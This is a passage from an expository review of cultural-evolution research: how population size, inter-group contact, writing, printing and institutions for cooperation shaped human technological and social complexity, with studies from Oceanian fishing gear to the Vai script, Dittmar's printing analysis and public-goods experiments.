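A more direct test is to compare many societies, as Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd did with the fishing gear of ten island and coastal peoples in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Islands suit the question because the sea partly separates their populations. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts on average. The number of kinds ranged from 13 in Malekula, in Vanuatu, to 71 in Hawaii.

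Results for foragers look different. Mark Collard and his colleagues compared 20 forager groups from around the world and found that population size had no effect on how elaborate their tools were. Groups had more elaborate tools where the climate made food supplies riskier. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a later study by the same team that reached a similar conclusion about North American foragers. A specialised tool may be worth the effort of making where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

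But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a clear effect of population size among 40 groups of farmers and herders. By itself, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, the study's measures of risk, had no significant effect. Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique, so he has no evident wish to defend Henrich's model.

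Vaesen and colleagues counted two studies for the population hypothesis and six against. Henrich and colleagues dispute this tally. They say that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another did not test the hypothesis.

They also argue that the studies of foragers measured the wrong population. The model uses the *effective population*, meaning everyone who shares information, and a census of one group can miss most of them. One of Collard's datasets treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone married between groups and held yearly rituals together. Several neighbouring peoples in northern California used the same shell money. The census figures were also doubtful. One source put the North Foothills Yokuts at 360 people and another at 3,900, and errors of this size could hide a real effect.

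Collard and colleagues reply that they used similar population estimates for farmers and still found an effect. Henrich and colleagues answer that the farming groups were much larger and more distinct, and included whole peoples such as the Vietnamese. Other explanations from Collard's team are that foragers may share information more freely, or that population may matter only above a certain size. The largest forager group had about 12,000 people, and many farming groups were far larger.

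Henrich's distinction between a census and an effective population is reasonable, but it can make the hypothesis hard to refute. If a small group has many tools, one can always suppose it had unrecorded contacts. A fair test would first measure who learns from whom and then count the tools. Kline and Boyd came closest to this by rating each island group's contact with others as high or low.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that Henrich's mechanism is responsible. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time smith or carpenter gets more practice than someone who has to do everything. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies accounted for this. Henrich and colleagues regard specialisation as partly a result of accumulated knowledge, since people divide up skills when there are too many for one person to learn. If so, specialisation is one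 way population size has its effect, and controlling for it would hide part of that effect.

Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence from outside toolmaking. Polynesian languages with more speakers gain new words faster and lose words more slowly. Larger cities also produce more patents, but this is weaker evidence because cities attract inventive people from elsewhere and contain many specialists.

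### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups made better ones, and smaller groups were more likely to lose the complicated, more rewarding tool and fall back on the simple one. In 2014 Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues similarly found that learners with several demonstrators kept up their skill at knot-tying and image editing better than learners with one.

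Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. They had 543 students fold planes to fly as far as possible. Most worked in chains of eight generations, with one, two or four people per generation. Before folding, they studied each plane from the previous generation for 90 seconds and saw how far it had flown. Another 31 worked alone and folded eight planes each.

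| Planes studied before each attempt | Change in distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| One's own previous plane | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | −0.23 m |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. Larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, but they failed to build on them. Raters who compared photographs found that participants in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes people saw, the less their own plane resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs were too many to hold in working memory.

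This fits Henrich's formula better than it may seem. Going from one plane to four adds about 1.4β, but if the extra planes confuse people enough to raise α by more than that, the group does worse. In the earlier experiments, people could look at the best performer's work and ignore the rest. More people to learn from seems to help when learners can tell whom to copy and don't have to study everybody.

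Paper planes may also be too easy to test the model's main prediction. Under the formula, a chain with one learner per generation can improve only if α is less than 0.577β, which means that people copy well or can easily find improvements themselves. The single-person chains did improve, so folding a plane is an easy skill in Henrich's terms, and his claim about small populations concerns hard skills.

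All these groups were tiny compared with a real society. The experiments show that access to more people can cause a skill to improve or survive, but they cannot show whether 4,000 people would keep a technique that 800 would lose.

### The collective brain and its connections

In a 2016 paper on the collective brain, Muthukrishna and Henrich argued that most innovations come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. On their account, a society innovates faster if more people are connected, if they copy more accurately and if they differ more from one another. These three conditions correspond closely to N, α and β.

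More connections between people can reduce the variety of things they try. Suppose one bowmaker has found a better shape for the wood, while another is experimenting with a new sinew lashing that does not yet work well. If everyone can see every bow, they will all copy the first bowmaker, and the second may give up. If the second lives in a remote valley, people there may go on improving the lashing. Years later a visitor could combine it with the better shape and make a bow that neither group would have produced.

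In a 2016 computer experiment, Derex and Boyd compared fully and partly connected groups of equal size. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead and soon converged on similar solutions. Partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and combined them into complex ones that no fully connected group reached. The task rewarded such combinations, however, and where there is a single path to the best design, separating people would probably just slow them down.

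Even very rare contact can have a large effect, as Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, show with a simulation. In each time step, every person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing a tool, and on average one invention in ten catches on. The chance that a group loses any particular tool is 0.1 divided by the number of people in it. An isolated group of 200 ends up with about 40 tools, because it then gains and loses 0.02 tools per step:

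200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 40 × 0.1/200.

Ben-Oren and colleagues then connected this group to another of 400 people. Migrants arrived hundreds of time steps apart, yet the smaller group's toolkit grew to about 135 tools. An isolated group would need roughly 370 people to maintain that many. About 55 of the tools were unique to the smaller group, which was more than it had in total when isolated. Some of these had come from the neighbours, who later lost them.

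This simulation generously assumes that migrants bring everything their group knows. If they bring only a tenth of it, the effect is about the same as if migration were ten times rarer. The result supports Henrich's complaint about census figures, since a few visitors unknown to ethnographers could give two groups of 200 very different toolkits. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, a simulation study, likewise found that exchange between camps could preserve complex culture even when people were thinly spread.

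In Ben-Oren and colleagues' model, two groups in close contact can keep more tools than one merged group with the same total population. A group of 400 has a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a given tool in each time step. A group of 200 has a 1 in 2,000 chance, but the chance that two such groups both lose it in the same step is only 1 in 4 million. If one group loses the tool, the other can reintroduce it, as migrants from Baffin Island did when they brought the kayak back to the Polar Inuit.

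This advantage depends on the two groups losing tools independently. If a change in the climate led both to abandon the same tool, neither could reintroduce it to the other. The advantage also disappears if a group loses a tool only when every member independently forgets it, because the chance that all 400 people forget it is then the same whether they live in one group or two.

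## What did writing and printing add?

A society without writing keeps most of its knowledge in people's memories and some in the objects they make. If the people who know a technique die before teaching it, the group may lose it, as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. Written records store information outside anyone's head. They came too late to explain how humans settled nearly every habitat on land, but they may help explain why human power has grown so much since.

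### What a written record changes

Most obviously, writing lets a society store more information. A room full of clay tablets can record thousands of debts, more than one storekeeper can remember.

Records can also outlive their authors. In the second century AD, the Alexandrian astronomer Ptolemy used Babylonian records of eclipses from 721 and 720 BC to calculate the motion of the Moon. An error in the estimate of the Moon's average speed that is too small to notice in one lifetime becomes obvious over eight centuries. Brahmin priests preserved the Vedic hymns for a very long time without writing, passing them on by heart with remarkable accuracy. But memorizing them took years of training, and it would be a poor way to keep thousands of dated observations.

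Readers can also compare two documents line by line, even if they never met either author. Some tasks are much easier with a list or table than with speech. Suppose a clerk writes farmers' names down the side of a table, days across the top and each delivery of grain in its own box. If the row totals add up to 61 baskets and the column totals to 64, the clerk knows there is a mistake. Someone listening to the same figures read aloud would find the mistake hard to spot.

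### From tokens to sentences

People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Archaeologists can follow its development from the beginning only in Mesopotamia. In *The Evolution of Writing* (2014), Denise Schmandt-Besserat traces Mesopotamian writing to small clay tokens that people used to count goods. An egg-shaped token stood for a jar of oil, a cone for a small measure of grain and a sphere for a large one. The table shows how an accountant might have recorded 33 jars of oil at each stage.

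| Approximate date | Method | Record of 33 jars of oil |
|---|---|---|
| From 8000 BC | Loose tokens | 33 egg-shaped tokens |
| 3500 BC | Tokens sealed in a hollow clay ball | 33 tokens inside, 33 marks pressed into the outside |
| 3200 BC | Clay tablet | 33 pressed marks |
| 3100 BC | Tablet with separate signs for numbers | Three circles (tens), three wedges (ones) and one sign for a jar of oil |
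| 3000 BC | Signs that also stand for sounds | The same seven marks, with the name of the person who delivered the oil |

Accountants began marking the clay balls that held their tokens because they could not see the tokens without breaking the clay. Once they had the marks, they no longer needed the tokens. Separate signs for numbers then saved labour, since seven marks could replace 33.

The need to write people's names led to signs for sounds. The Sumerian name "An Gives Life" was written with a star, which stood for the sky god An, and an arrow, because the words for "arrow" and "life" sounded alike. Scribes could write any word this way. The first texts not about goods were names and titles in royal tombs, from about 2700 to 2600 BC, and literature came later. Like the kayak keel, writing developed through small improvements, and nobody had to foresee the result.

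Englund, in *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform*, disputes part of Schmandt-Besserat's account. He agrees that the simple tokens led to written numbers, but thinks she reads too much into the more elaborate ones. He also shows that scribes soon wrote more than accounts. Lists of words make up less than 1% of the earliest tablets, but close to 20% of those from the next phase.

The accounts were already sophisticated. Officials simplified calculations by using an artificial year of twelve 30-day months. One pair of tablets apparently records small daily issues of grain over three years. At 5 litres a day, the total would be 5 × 360 × 3 = 5,400 litres. In a surviving school exercise, the student had to work out how much grain various products required. 300 items that each took a twentieth of a measure needed 15 measures, and 6,000 items that each took a thirtieth needed 200. The exercise ends with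 grand totals.

### Did literacy change how people think?

In a 1963 essay, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt claimed that writing not only stored information but also made people more critical and more logical. Without records, they argued, people unknowingly adjust their accounts of the past to fit the present. Around 1900 the Gonja of northern Ghana said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each of its seven divisions. Sixty years later two divisions had disappeared, and the Gonja said that the founder had five sons. Only someone with a written copy of the earlier version could see that the story had changed. Goody and Watt thought that the alphabet had spread literacy in ancient Greece and so encouraged people there to question inherited stories and study the rules of argument.

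Walter Ong, a literary scholar, argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing restructures consciousness. He thought that people who have never encountered writing think in terms of concrete situations and rarely in abstract categories. He relied heavily on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria had conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. One man who could not read replied that he had only ever seen a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. His answer may show a reluctance to discuss unfamiliar places with a stranger more than an inability to reason.

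A more general problem with such evidence is that most people learn to read at school, where they also practise answering odd questions from adults who already know the answer. Scribner and Cole (*Literacy without Schooling*, 1978) separated literacy from schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with a sign for each syllable. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, and they had learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. They used it mainly for letters, business accounts and lists of gifts at funerals.

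Scribner and Cole first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included the sorting and reasoning tasks that other psychologists had used to argue that literacy promotes abstract thought. People with more schooling did better, but men who knew only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read.

The researchers then tested the narrower idea that learning to read makes people better at analysing language. Vai readers were slightly better at some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but they had no general advantage. People who did well on one of these tasks were hardly more likely to do well on another.

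Finally, Scribner and Cole watched what people did with the script and designed tasks that drew on the same skills. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave much more information both times. They also usually began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letter writers begin by telling the reader what to expect.

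Vai is difficult to read because it has no spaces between words and no marks for tone. Readers often say the syllables aloud in different ways until they hear a sentence. Scribner and Cole based another task on this difficulty, playing recordings of sentences broken into separate syllables. The most experienced readers understood these best, but readers had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words.

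The Vai results are strong evidence against the claim that learning to read is enough to make people think abstractly. The evidence that reading improves particular skills is somewhat weaker, because nobody assigned people at random to learn the script. Men who were already good at explaining things may have been more inclined to write letters. But that would not easily explain why readers did better with separate syllables but not with separate words.

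The study is a less direct test of Goody and Watt because the Vai had no large libraries or long tradition of written argument. Scribner and Cole suggest that literacy may have broader effects where people use it for more purposes. They also warn against confusing the effects of literacy on a person with its effects over history. In the Gonja story, for example, a reader could notice that two sons had vanished by checking the old document, even if literacy had not changed how the reader thought. A society can also benefit from records that few of its members can read. As late as 1820, only about one adult in eight worldwide was literate.

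### Did writing create states?

Opie and Atkinson argue in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* that writing arose because early states needed to know who owed them what. They build on the political scientist James Scott's theory that the first states resembled protection rackets in forcing farmers to hand over part of their grain. Wheat, barley, rice and maize are easy to tax because they grow above ground, ripen at a predictable time and keep well. Root crops such as manioc are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until the tax collector has gone.

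To test the theory, Opie and Atkinson mapped the traits of 868 cultures onto a family tree of the world's languages. If related cultures share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too, so researchers can estimate which traits appeared first. Opie and Atkinson conclude that grain growing tended to come before states, and that societies adopted writing to record taxes.

The method is better at finding the order of events than their cause. It also works best for traits that people inherit from their ancestors, but most societies borrowed writing from neighbours, who often spoke unrelated languages. The Mesopotamian tablets are more direct evidence, because they show officials using the earliest writing to track grain, animals and labour.

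Writing may also have strengthened the states that adopted it. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) compared 32 Mesopotamian polities (independent political units of any size) between 3500 and 2900 BCE. It found a link between writing and construction, and treats construction as a sign of what a state could do. It is hard to tell cause from effect, because a polity with large building projects would also have had more need to keep accounts.

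Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for a sequence over much longer periods. They used data on 285 polities in 30 regions from Seshat, a database in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century. Four of the nine measures concerned size: total population, territory, the population of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five were writing, kinds of text, money, government and infrastructure.

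The team reduced the nine measures to two scores. One rises when a polity becomes larger and more elaborate in any respect. The other measures how advanced a polity's writing, texts and money are for its size. As polities became more complex, this second score on average fell, then rose, then fell again. Shin and colleagues infer that polities grow until poor record-keeping and exchange start to hold them back, and resume growing after improving both. They call the first turning point the scale threshold and the second the information threshold.

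In *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert report that example polities near the scale threshold had a median population of about 23,000, and those near the information threshold about 87,000. Uruk, where archaeologists have found the earliest tablets, had perhaps 40,000 people or more, which fits this pattern.

If the pattern is real, writing helped large societies become much larger but did not create the first ones. The evidence is suggestive at best. A change in the average direction of growth does not show that anything had been blocking growth, and the second score accounts for only 6% of the variation between polities. That score also combines writing with money, so it cannot show which mattered more. The researchers call their model tentative, according to *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022).

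### The Inca khipu

The Inca empire suggests that large states may not need writing. It stretched about 4,000 km along the Andes and may have had ten million people or more, yet no known Inca record can be read as speech. Officials used the *khipu*, a set of knotted strings hanging from a main cord.

Scholars have been able to read the numbers knotted into khipus since the early twentieth century. The position of a group of knots shows whether it represents ones, tens or hundreds. For 243, a record-keeper tied two knots in the hundreds position, four in the tens position and a long knot with three turns at the end. An empty position meant zero. Some khipus have a cord that gives the total of the others, and officials apparently combined local totals into regional ones. Spanish writers reported that khipus also held histories, but nobody has shown whether the knots could represent words or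 only helped a trained specialist remember the histories.

In Shin and colleagues' data, Inca Cuzco is the only case from the Americas that passes the information threshold, and its score for writing, texts and money is very low. Kohler and colleagues count knotted cords as a writing system. The Inca case then fits the idea that large states need writing, but only if "writing" includes any lasting record.

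The Inca example suggests that a large state needs durable accounts but can do without written sentences. Similarly, officials in Uruk, in Mesopotamia, kept accounts for centuries before anyone wrote down ordinary speech. The lack of written sentences may still have limited the Inca in other ways. An official could learn from a khipu how many llamas a province owed, but as far as anyone knows, a stranger could not have learned an argument from one.

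Shin and colleagues also suggest that societies in the Americas may have lacked writing because they stayed too small to need it, rather than the other way round. Few had animals that could carry heavy loads, which made large territories hard to hold together. The study's sample leaves out the Maya, who had full writing, and the Aztecs, so it is a weak test of this idea.

### Printing and the growth of cities

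Johannes Gutenberg set up a press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Over the next fifty years, printers opened presses in some 200 European cities, and the price of books fell by about two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) asked whether those cities then grew faster.

Dittmar found that a city with a printing press before 1500 was about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities and other influences. But printers might have chosen cities with good prospects. As a first check, he looked at growth between 1400 and 1500. The cities that had a press by 1500 had not grown significantly faster than the rest over that century, and most of them had no press for most of it.

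He then used cities' distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing. Casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained under Gutenberg and his partners or under their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with growth before printing, but afterwards nearer cities grew faster. If distance affected growth only through printing, this difference was due to presses, even if printers also favoured promising cities.

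This method gives a much larger effect of about 78%, but the estimate is very uncertain, with the usual margin of error running from about 1% to 215%. Dittmar also repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. This makes it less likely that his result merely reflects the advantages of being near the centre of Europe, though it does not rule out the influence of something else that spread from the area around Mainz.

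Ports got most of the benefit, while inland cities with presses gained little. Dittmar thinks this is because printed manuals taught skills that merchants needed. The first known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into trade, and later manuals explained bookkeeping, interest and currency conversion. But cities grew mainly by attracting migrants, so their growth is an imperfect measure of how much richer Europe became. Economists have found no clear rise in productivity across whole countries.

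### Identical copies

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing also transformed science, because scholars in different places could work from the same text.

Printing allows people to remove the errors that copying by hand tends to add over time. Suppose each scribe miscopies 1% of the figures in an astronomical table of 1,000 entries. If ten scribes each copy the previous scribe's version, about 96 entries will be wrong at the end, and another chain of copies will have different mistakes. A printer who is just as careless makes about ten mistakes, but every copy in the edition has the same ten. A reader in Kraków can report one of them to the printer in Nuremberg, who can correct it in every copy of the next edition.

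Eisenstein's examples include the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. As a teenager in 1563, he compared printed tables with the sky when Jupiter and Saturn passed close to each other. Tables in the tradition of Ptolemy were wrong by about a month, and those based on Copernicus by several days. Brahe then spent decades making better observations. Earlier astronomers had also noticed errors in tables, but before printing, few students could have afforded rival sets to compare.

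Another historian, Adrian Johns, objected in 1998 that early printed books were much less reliable than Eisenstein implied. Printers pirated one another's work and corrected pages partway through a run, so copies of the same edition could differ. Johns argued that readers came to trust print only because printers, booksellers and scholars worked to make it trustworthy. Presses also produced a lot of propaganda, and Dittmar suggests that the religious wars it contributed to may have offset some of printing's economic benefits in Germany. Printing let people collect corrections from all over Europe, but somebody still had to check the claims and want to correct them.

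### What is hard to put on paper

People often know how to do things they cannot fully explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. A stoneworker may know how hard to strike a core without being able to describe the force, and a written description would not give a beginner the same feel for it.

Knowledge of how to print spread mainly through people who had learned the craft. Printers needed the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony for their type, as well as skill with ink and the press. Dittmar notes that the first known published instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's invention. Printers had a good reason to keep the skill secret, so the delay does not show that it was impossible to write down.

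In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser already described in published articles. He found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and even that did not guarantee success.

One hidden requirement was that certain electrical connections had to be short. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, and some scientists with a working laser did not realise that the length mattered. Once they understood this, they could write it down. Some tacit knowledge is therefore unwritten only because nobody has noticed it, but other skills take practice even with perfect instructions.

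## What did large-scale cooperation and institutions add?

An official can use written accounts to see which farmers owe grain, but the farmers still need a reason to hand it over. Canals, courts and armies depend on contributions from people who mostly don't know one another. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* treats this capacity to cooperate with strangers as a third explanation of human success, alongside individual intelligence and cumulative culture. Much of the debate concerns *institutions*, which are lasting sets of rules and roles that organise people's behaviour, such as courts, markets and scientific societies.

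### Why free riding pays

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose ten farmers have 10 coins each and can spend them on a canal. Every coin spent produces benefits worth 3 coins, which all ten share equally. If everyone pays, each farmer ends up with 30. If one keeps his money, the total benefit is 270 coins, so each farmer's share is 27. With the 10 he kept, he ends up with 37.

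A farmer gains 7 coins by not paying, whatever the others do, because he would get back only 3 of the 10 coins he paid. If all ten farmers reason this way, nobody builds the canal and each keeps his 10 coins. With 1,000 farmers and the same total return on each contribution, a farmer who paid 10 coins would get back only 0.03.

Most animals that cooperate do so with relatives or familiar partners. Familiarity could also help the ten farmers if the canal needs repairs every year. Suppose they all permanently stop paying once anyone cheats. A cheat then gains 7 coins once but loses 20 in every later year, so paying is worthwhile if the chance that the scheme continues from one year to the next is above 7/27, or about 26%. But among 1,000 farmers, someone will always fail to pay, perhaps by mistake, and everyone would then lose the canal.

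### Reputation, punishment and paid enforcers

Punishing only the cheat is more practical. Neighbours can refuse to lend him tools or help with his harvest at little loss to themselves, but they need to know what he did. A village of 50 has 1,225 pairs of people, and a town of 5,000 has about 12.5 million, so most townspeople know nothing about most of the others.

Farmers could also fine free riders, and any fine above 7 coins would make contributing the better choice. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four students play a similar game and reshuffled the groups after every round. Contributions fell over time when students could not punish one another, and rose when they could pay to reduce a free rider's earnings.

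Punishment creates its own free-rider problem, because everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else. Suppose confronting a cheat costs 2 coins and persuades him to pay from then on. In a group of ten, a farmer who confronts him gains 3 coins a year, more than she spent. In a group of 1,000, she gains 0.03 coins a year and would need 67 years to recover the 2 coins.

People may punish others because they share a norm, a standard of behaviour they feel others ought to follow. Turkana herders in Kenya have no central government, yet they assemble raiding parties of about 300 men, many of them strangers to one another. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found in 2011 that men who deserted or showed cowardice could expect their own community to beat or fine them. Norms do not always favour cooperation. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a public-goods game in 16 cities in 2008, participants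 in some cities also punished the most generous contributors, and cooperation there stayed low.

Another solution is to pay people for catching cheats. *Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) describes Spanish irrigation communities in which farmers choose monitors from among themselves and let them keep a third of any fine they collect. In an earlier model that the paper builds on, groups came to spend about 15–20% of their public good on monitoring and punishment. If the canal builders did the same, each would end up with 24 to 25.5 coins instead of 30, which is still far more than 10.

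### Fairness towards strangers in 15 populations

Some evolutionary psychologists think people are fair to strangers because human minds evolved in small groups, where almost everyone was a relative or a lasting acquaintance. On this view, modern people treat strangers as if they would meet them again. If that were the whole explanation, fairness should not vary much with the kind of society.

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and 13 colleagues tested this with 2,148 people from 15 populations. They included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought none of their food, and wage earners in Missouri, who bought all of it. Participants played up to three games with anonymous partners for a day's local wage:

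- In the dictator game, one player divided the money and the other had no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the second player could reject an offer, which left both with nothing.
- In the third-party game, an onlooker could pay to punish the divider. With $100 to divide, the onlooker held $50 and could spend $10 of it to take $30 from the divider.

In the dictator game, people offered more of the money in places where households bought more of their food. Average offers ranged from 26% to 47%, and the share of food that people bought accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Two peoples in New Guinea were exceptions, making fairly high offers although they bought little food.

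Punishment depended more on the size of the community. In the team's statistical model, the most common choice would be to punish no offers in a community of 50 people, but every offer below half in a community of 5,000. This is consistent with the idea that gossip keeps people honest in small communities but fails in large ones.

The evidence on religion is much weaker. Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 percentage points more than others in the dictator and ultimatum games, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent. Only about one participant in nine belonged to neither religion, so Henrich and his colleagues call any conclusion tentative.

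The results are good evidence that evolved psychology alone does not determine how people treat strangers. They do not show that markets make people fairer, because people who already trust strangers may find it easier to trade, or a game played for cash may remind shoppers of the rules they follow in shops. Individuals may also adjust to their circumstances without learning a norm from anyone.

### Selection between groups

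If norms differ between societies, those that help a society prosper may spread and displace others. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began developing this theory, called *cultural group selection*, in the 1980s. A group whose members maintain their canals may grow faster and found new villages, or conquer its neighbours. Members of less successful groups may also copy its rules, or join it and adopt them.

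Natural selection on genes rarely works this way, because migration and intermarriage keep neighbouring groups genetically similar. Cultural differences survive migration better, since newcomers tend to adopt local customs and may suffer for ignoring them. A simple formula shows why this matters. If *F* is the share of all variation that lies between groups, a costly behaviour can spread through group competition when

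benefit to the group ÷ cost to the individual > (1 − *F*)/*F*.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated *F*, the share of variation that lies between groups, at about 0.08 for answers to a survey of values and about 0.005 for genes. For group selection to favour a cooperative trait, its benefit to the group would have to be about 12 times the loss to the individual if the trait is cultural, and about 200 times if it is genetic. This makes cultural group selection much more plausible than genetic group selection, although survey answers may not match behaviour.

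Selection between groups can be slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out. At that rate, a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region. That is fast enough to have shaped the states of the last 5,000 years, but too slow to explain industrial growth. Institutions can spread faster when people copy them. German dye companies set up some of the first industrial research laboratories in the late 1800s and dominated the world market by 1900, and companies elsewhere copied the idea within decades.

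Critics accept that well-organised societies have often displaced others, but they doubt the theory's account of how groups come to differ and stay different. Early versions relied on people copying the majority even against their own interests. In experiments, however, people often copy whoever earns most, which tends to spread selfishness within a group. People also seem to punish others mainly when doing so is likely to benefit them later. Boyd now argues that punishment makes it in people's own interest to follow a norm, so groups with different stable rules can compete without needing altruists. This answers part of the objection but doesn't explain why people punish.

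The critics also point out that groups can improve their rules without competing against other groups. In the 1970s about 100 fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how they solved the problem. The fishermen listed the fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. If someone took a spot out of turn, the fisherman assigned to it that day would find him there.

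### Rules that people make for themselves

Ostrom's cases inspired a rival account. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (2016), Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann distinguish between an economic game and a political game. In the economic game, people make choices such as whether to contribute to a canal. In the political game, they bargain over the rules of the economic one. They argue that good rules make it in selfish people's interest to cooperate, however large the group.

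Repeated dealings can support cooperation even without formal rules, as the canal example showed, but Powers and colleagues describe three obstacles. First, many patterns of behaviour can be stable, so people who act separately may get stuck in a bad one. Bargaining lets them agree on a better one. Second, people may care too little about the future to cooperate. Between 1200 and 1800, many villages in the Italian Alps required a majority vote for sales of rights to common land, so families could not easily take what they wanted and leave. Third, people may not know who has cheated, but monitors and regular assemblies can tell them.

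Merchants who traded with strangers needed similar information. In the Law Merchant system that Powers and colleagues describe, a medieval trader could pay a judge to find out whether a possible partner had any disputes on record. The judge could not force a cheat to pay a fine, but a trader with an unpaid fine would find few partners. The example shows how reputation could work among people who had never met. Some historians doubt that medieval merchants had any such uniform system, so the example may not closely match what they did.

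Negotiating rules also takes time. In the model of Powers, Perret and Currie, people discuss a rule until their opinions are close enough, and the longer they talk, the fewer children they can raise. Discussion takes longer as a group grows, especially if everyone has equal influence. Simulated groups therefore tended to develop leaders as they grew. This may help explain why societies became less equal after farming began. However, leaders can also make rules that mainly benefit themselves.

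In a later review, *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (2021), Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann conclude that self-interest largely drives people's dealings with non-relatives. Cultural group selection could still explain why some rules spread further than others. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether rules arise by chance or by negotiation.

### How much foresight does an institution need?

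Cultural group selection requires almost no foresight. A society can benefit from a rule its members misunderstand, much as a family can benefit from a manioc recipe nobody can explain. Copying a successful neighbour requires only slightly more foresight, though people may copy the wrong custom.

The bargaining account seems to require more reasoning, since people must compare a proposed rule with the current one. But Powers, Perret and Currie say that it does not require full rationality, because people can find better rules by trial and error or by copying others. The fishermen of Alanya, for example, took about ten years to settle on their system. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* likewise attributes the growth of institutions to both deliberate choice and undirected processes.

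Deliberately designed institutions have often worked badly. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that people are poor at recognising which rules help a group think well, and cite evidence that even experts underestimate how much people gain from arguing with one another. Rules are also much harder to test than bows, because a country can try only one constitution at a time and may not see the results for decades. Greater foresight would therefore be especially valuable in designing institutions, but also especially hard to acquire.

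### The timing argument

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that yearly output per person worldwide rose twelvefold, from about $615 in 1700 to about $7,600 in 2008, adjusted for inflation. The population also grew about elevenfold, so total output increased by a factor of more than 130.

Three centuries are only about 12 generations, too few for genetic change to have caused much of this rise. Suppose, generously, that people with higher scores on intelligence tests had more children, so that the average parent scored 1.5 points above the average for their generation. If children inherited half of that advantage, average scores would rise by 0.75 points per generation, or 9 points over the whole period. People who score 9 points higher do not produce twelve times as much. Augustine Kong and colleagues also found some evidence of selection in the opposite direction, reporting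 in 2017 that genetic variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990.

Individual countries can grow even faster. By Maddison's figures, output per person in South Korea rose about sixteenfold between 1960 and 2008.

One reply is that ability can change without genetic change. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by nearly three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the *Flynn effect*. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that some of the largest gains came on tests of abstract patterns, which psychologists had considered free of cultural influence. Scores in rural American towns rose sharply as schools, roads and railways arrived. A similar rise followed half a century later in Guatemala, and half a century after that among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon.

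Schooling and better health both helped raise intelligence test scores. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raises scores by about one to five points. Iodine deficiency impairs brain development, and James Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodised salt, introduced in the United States in 1924, raised scores by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population.

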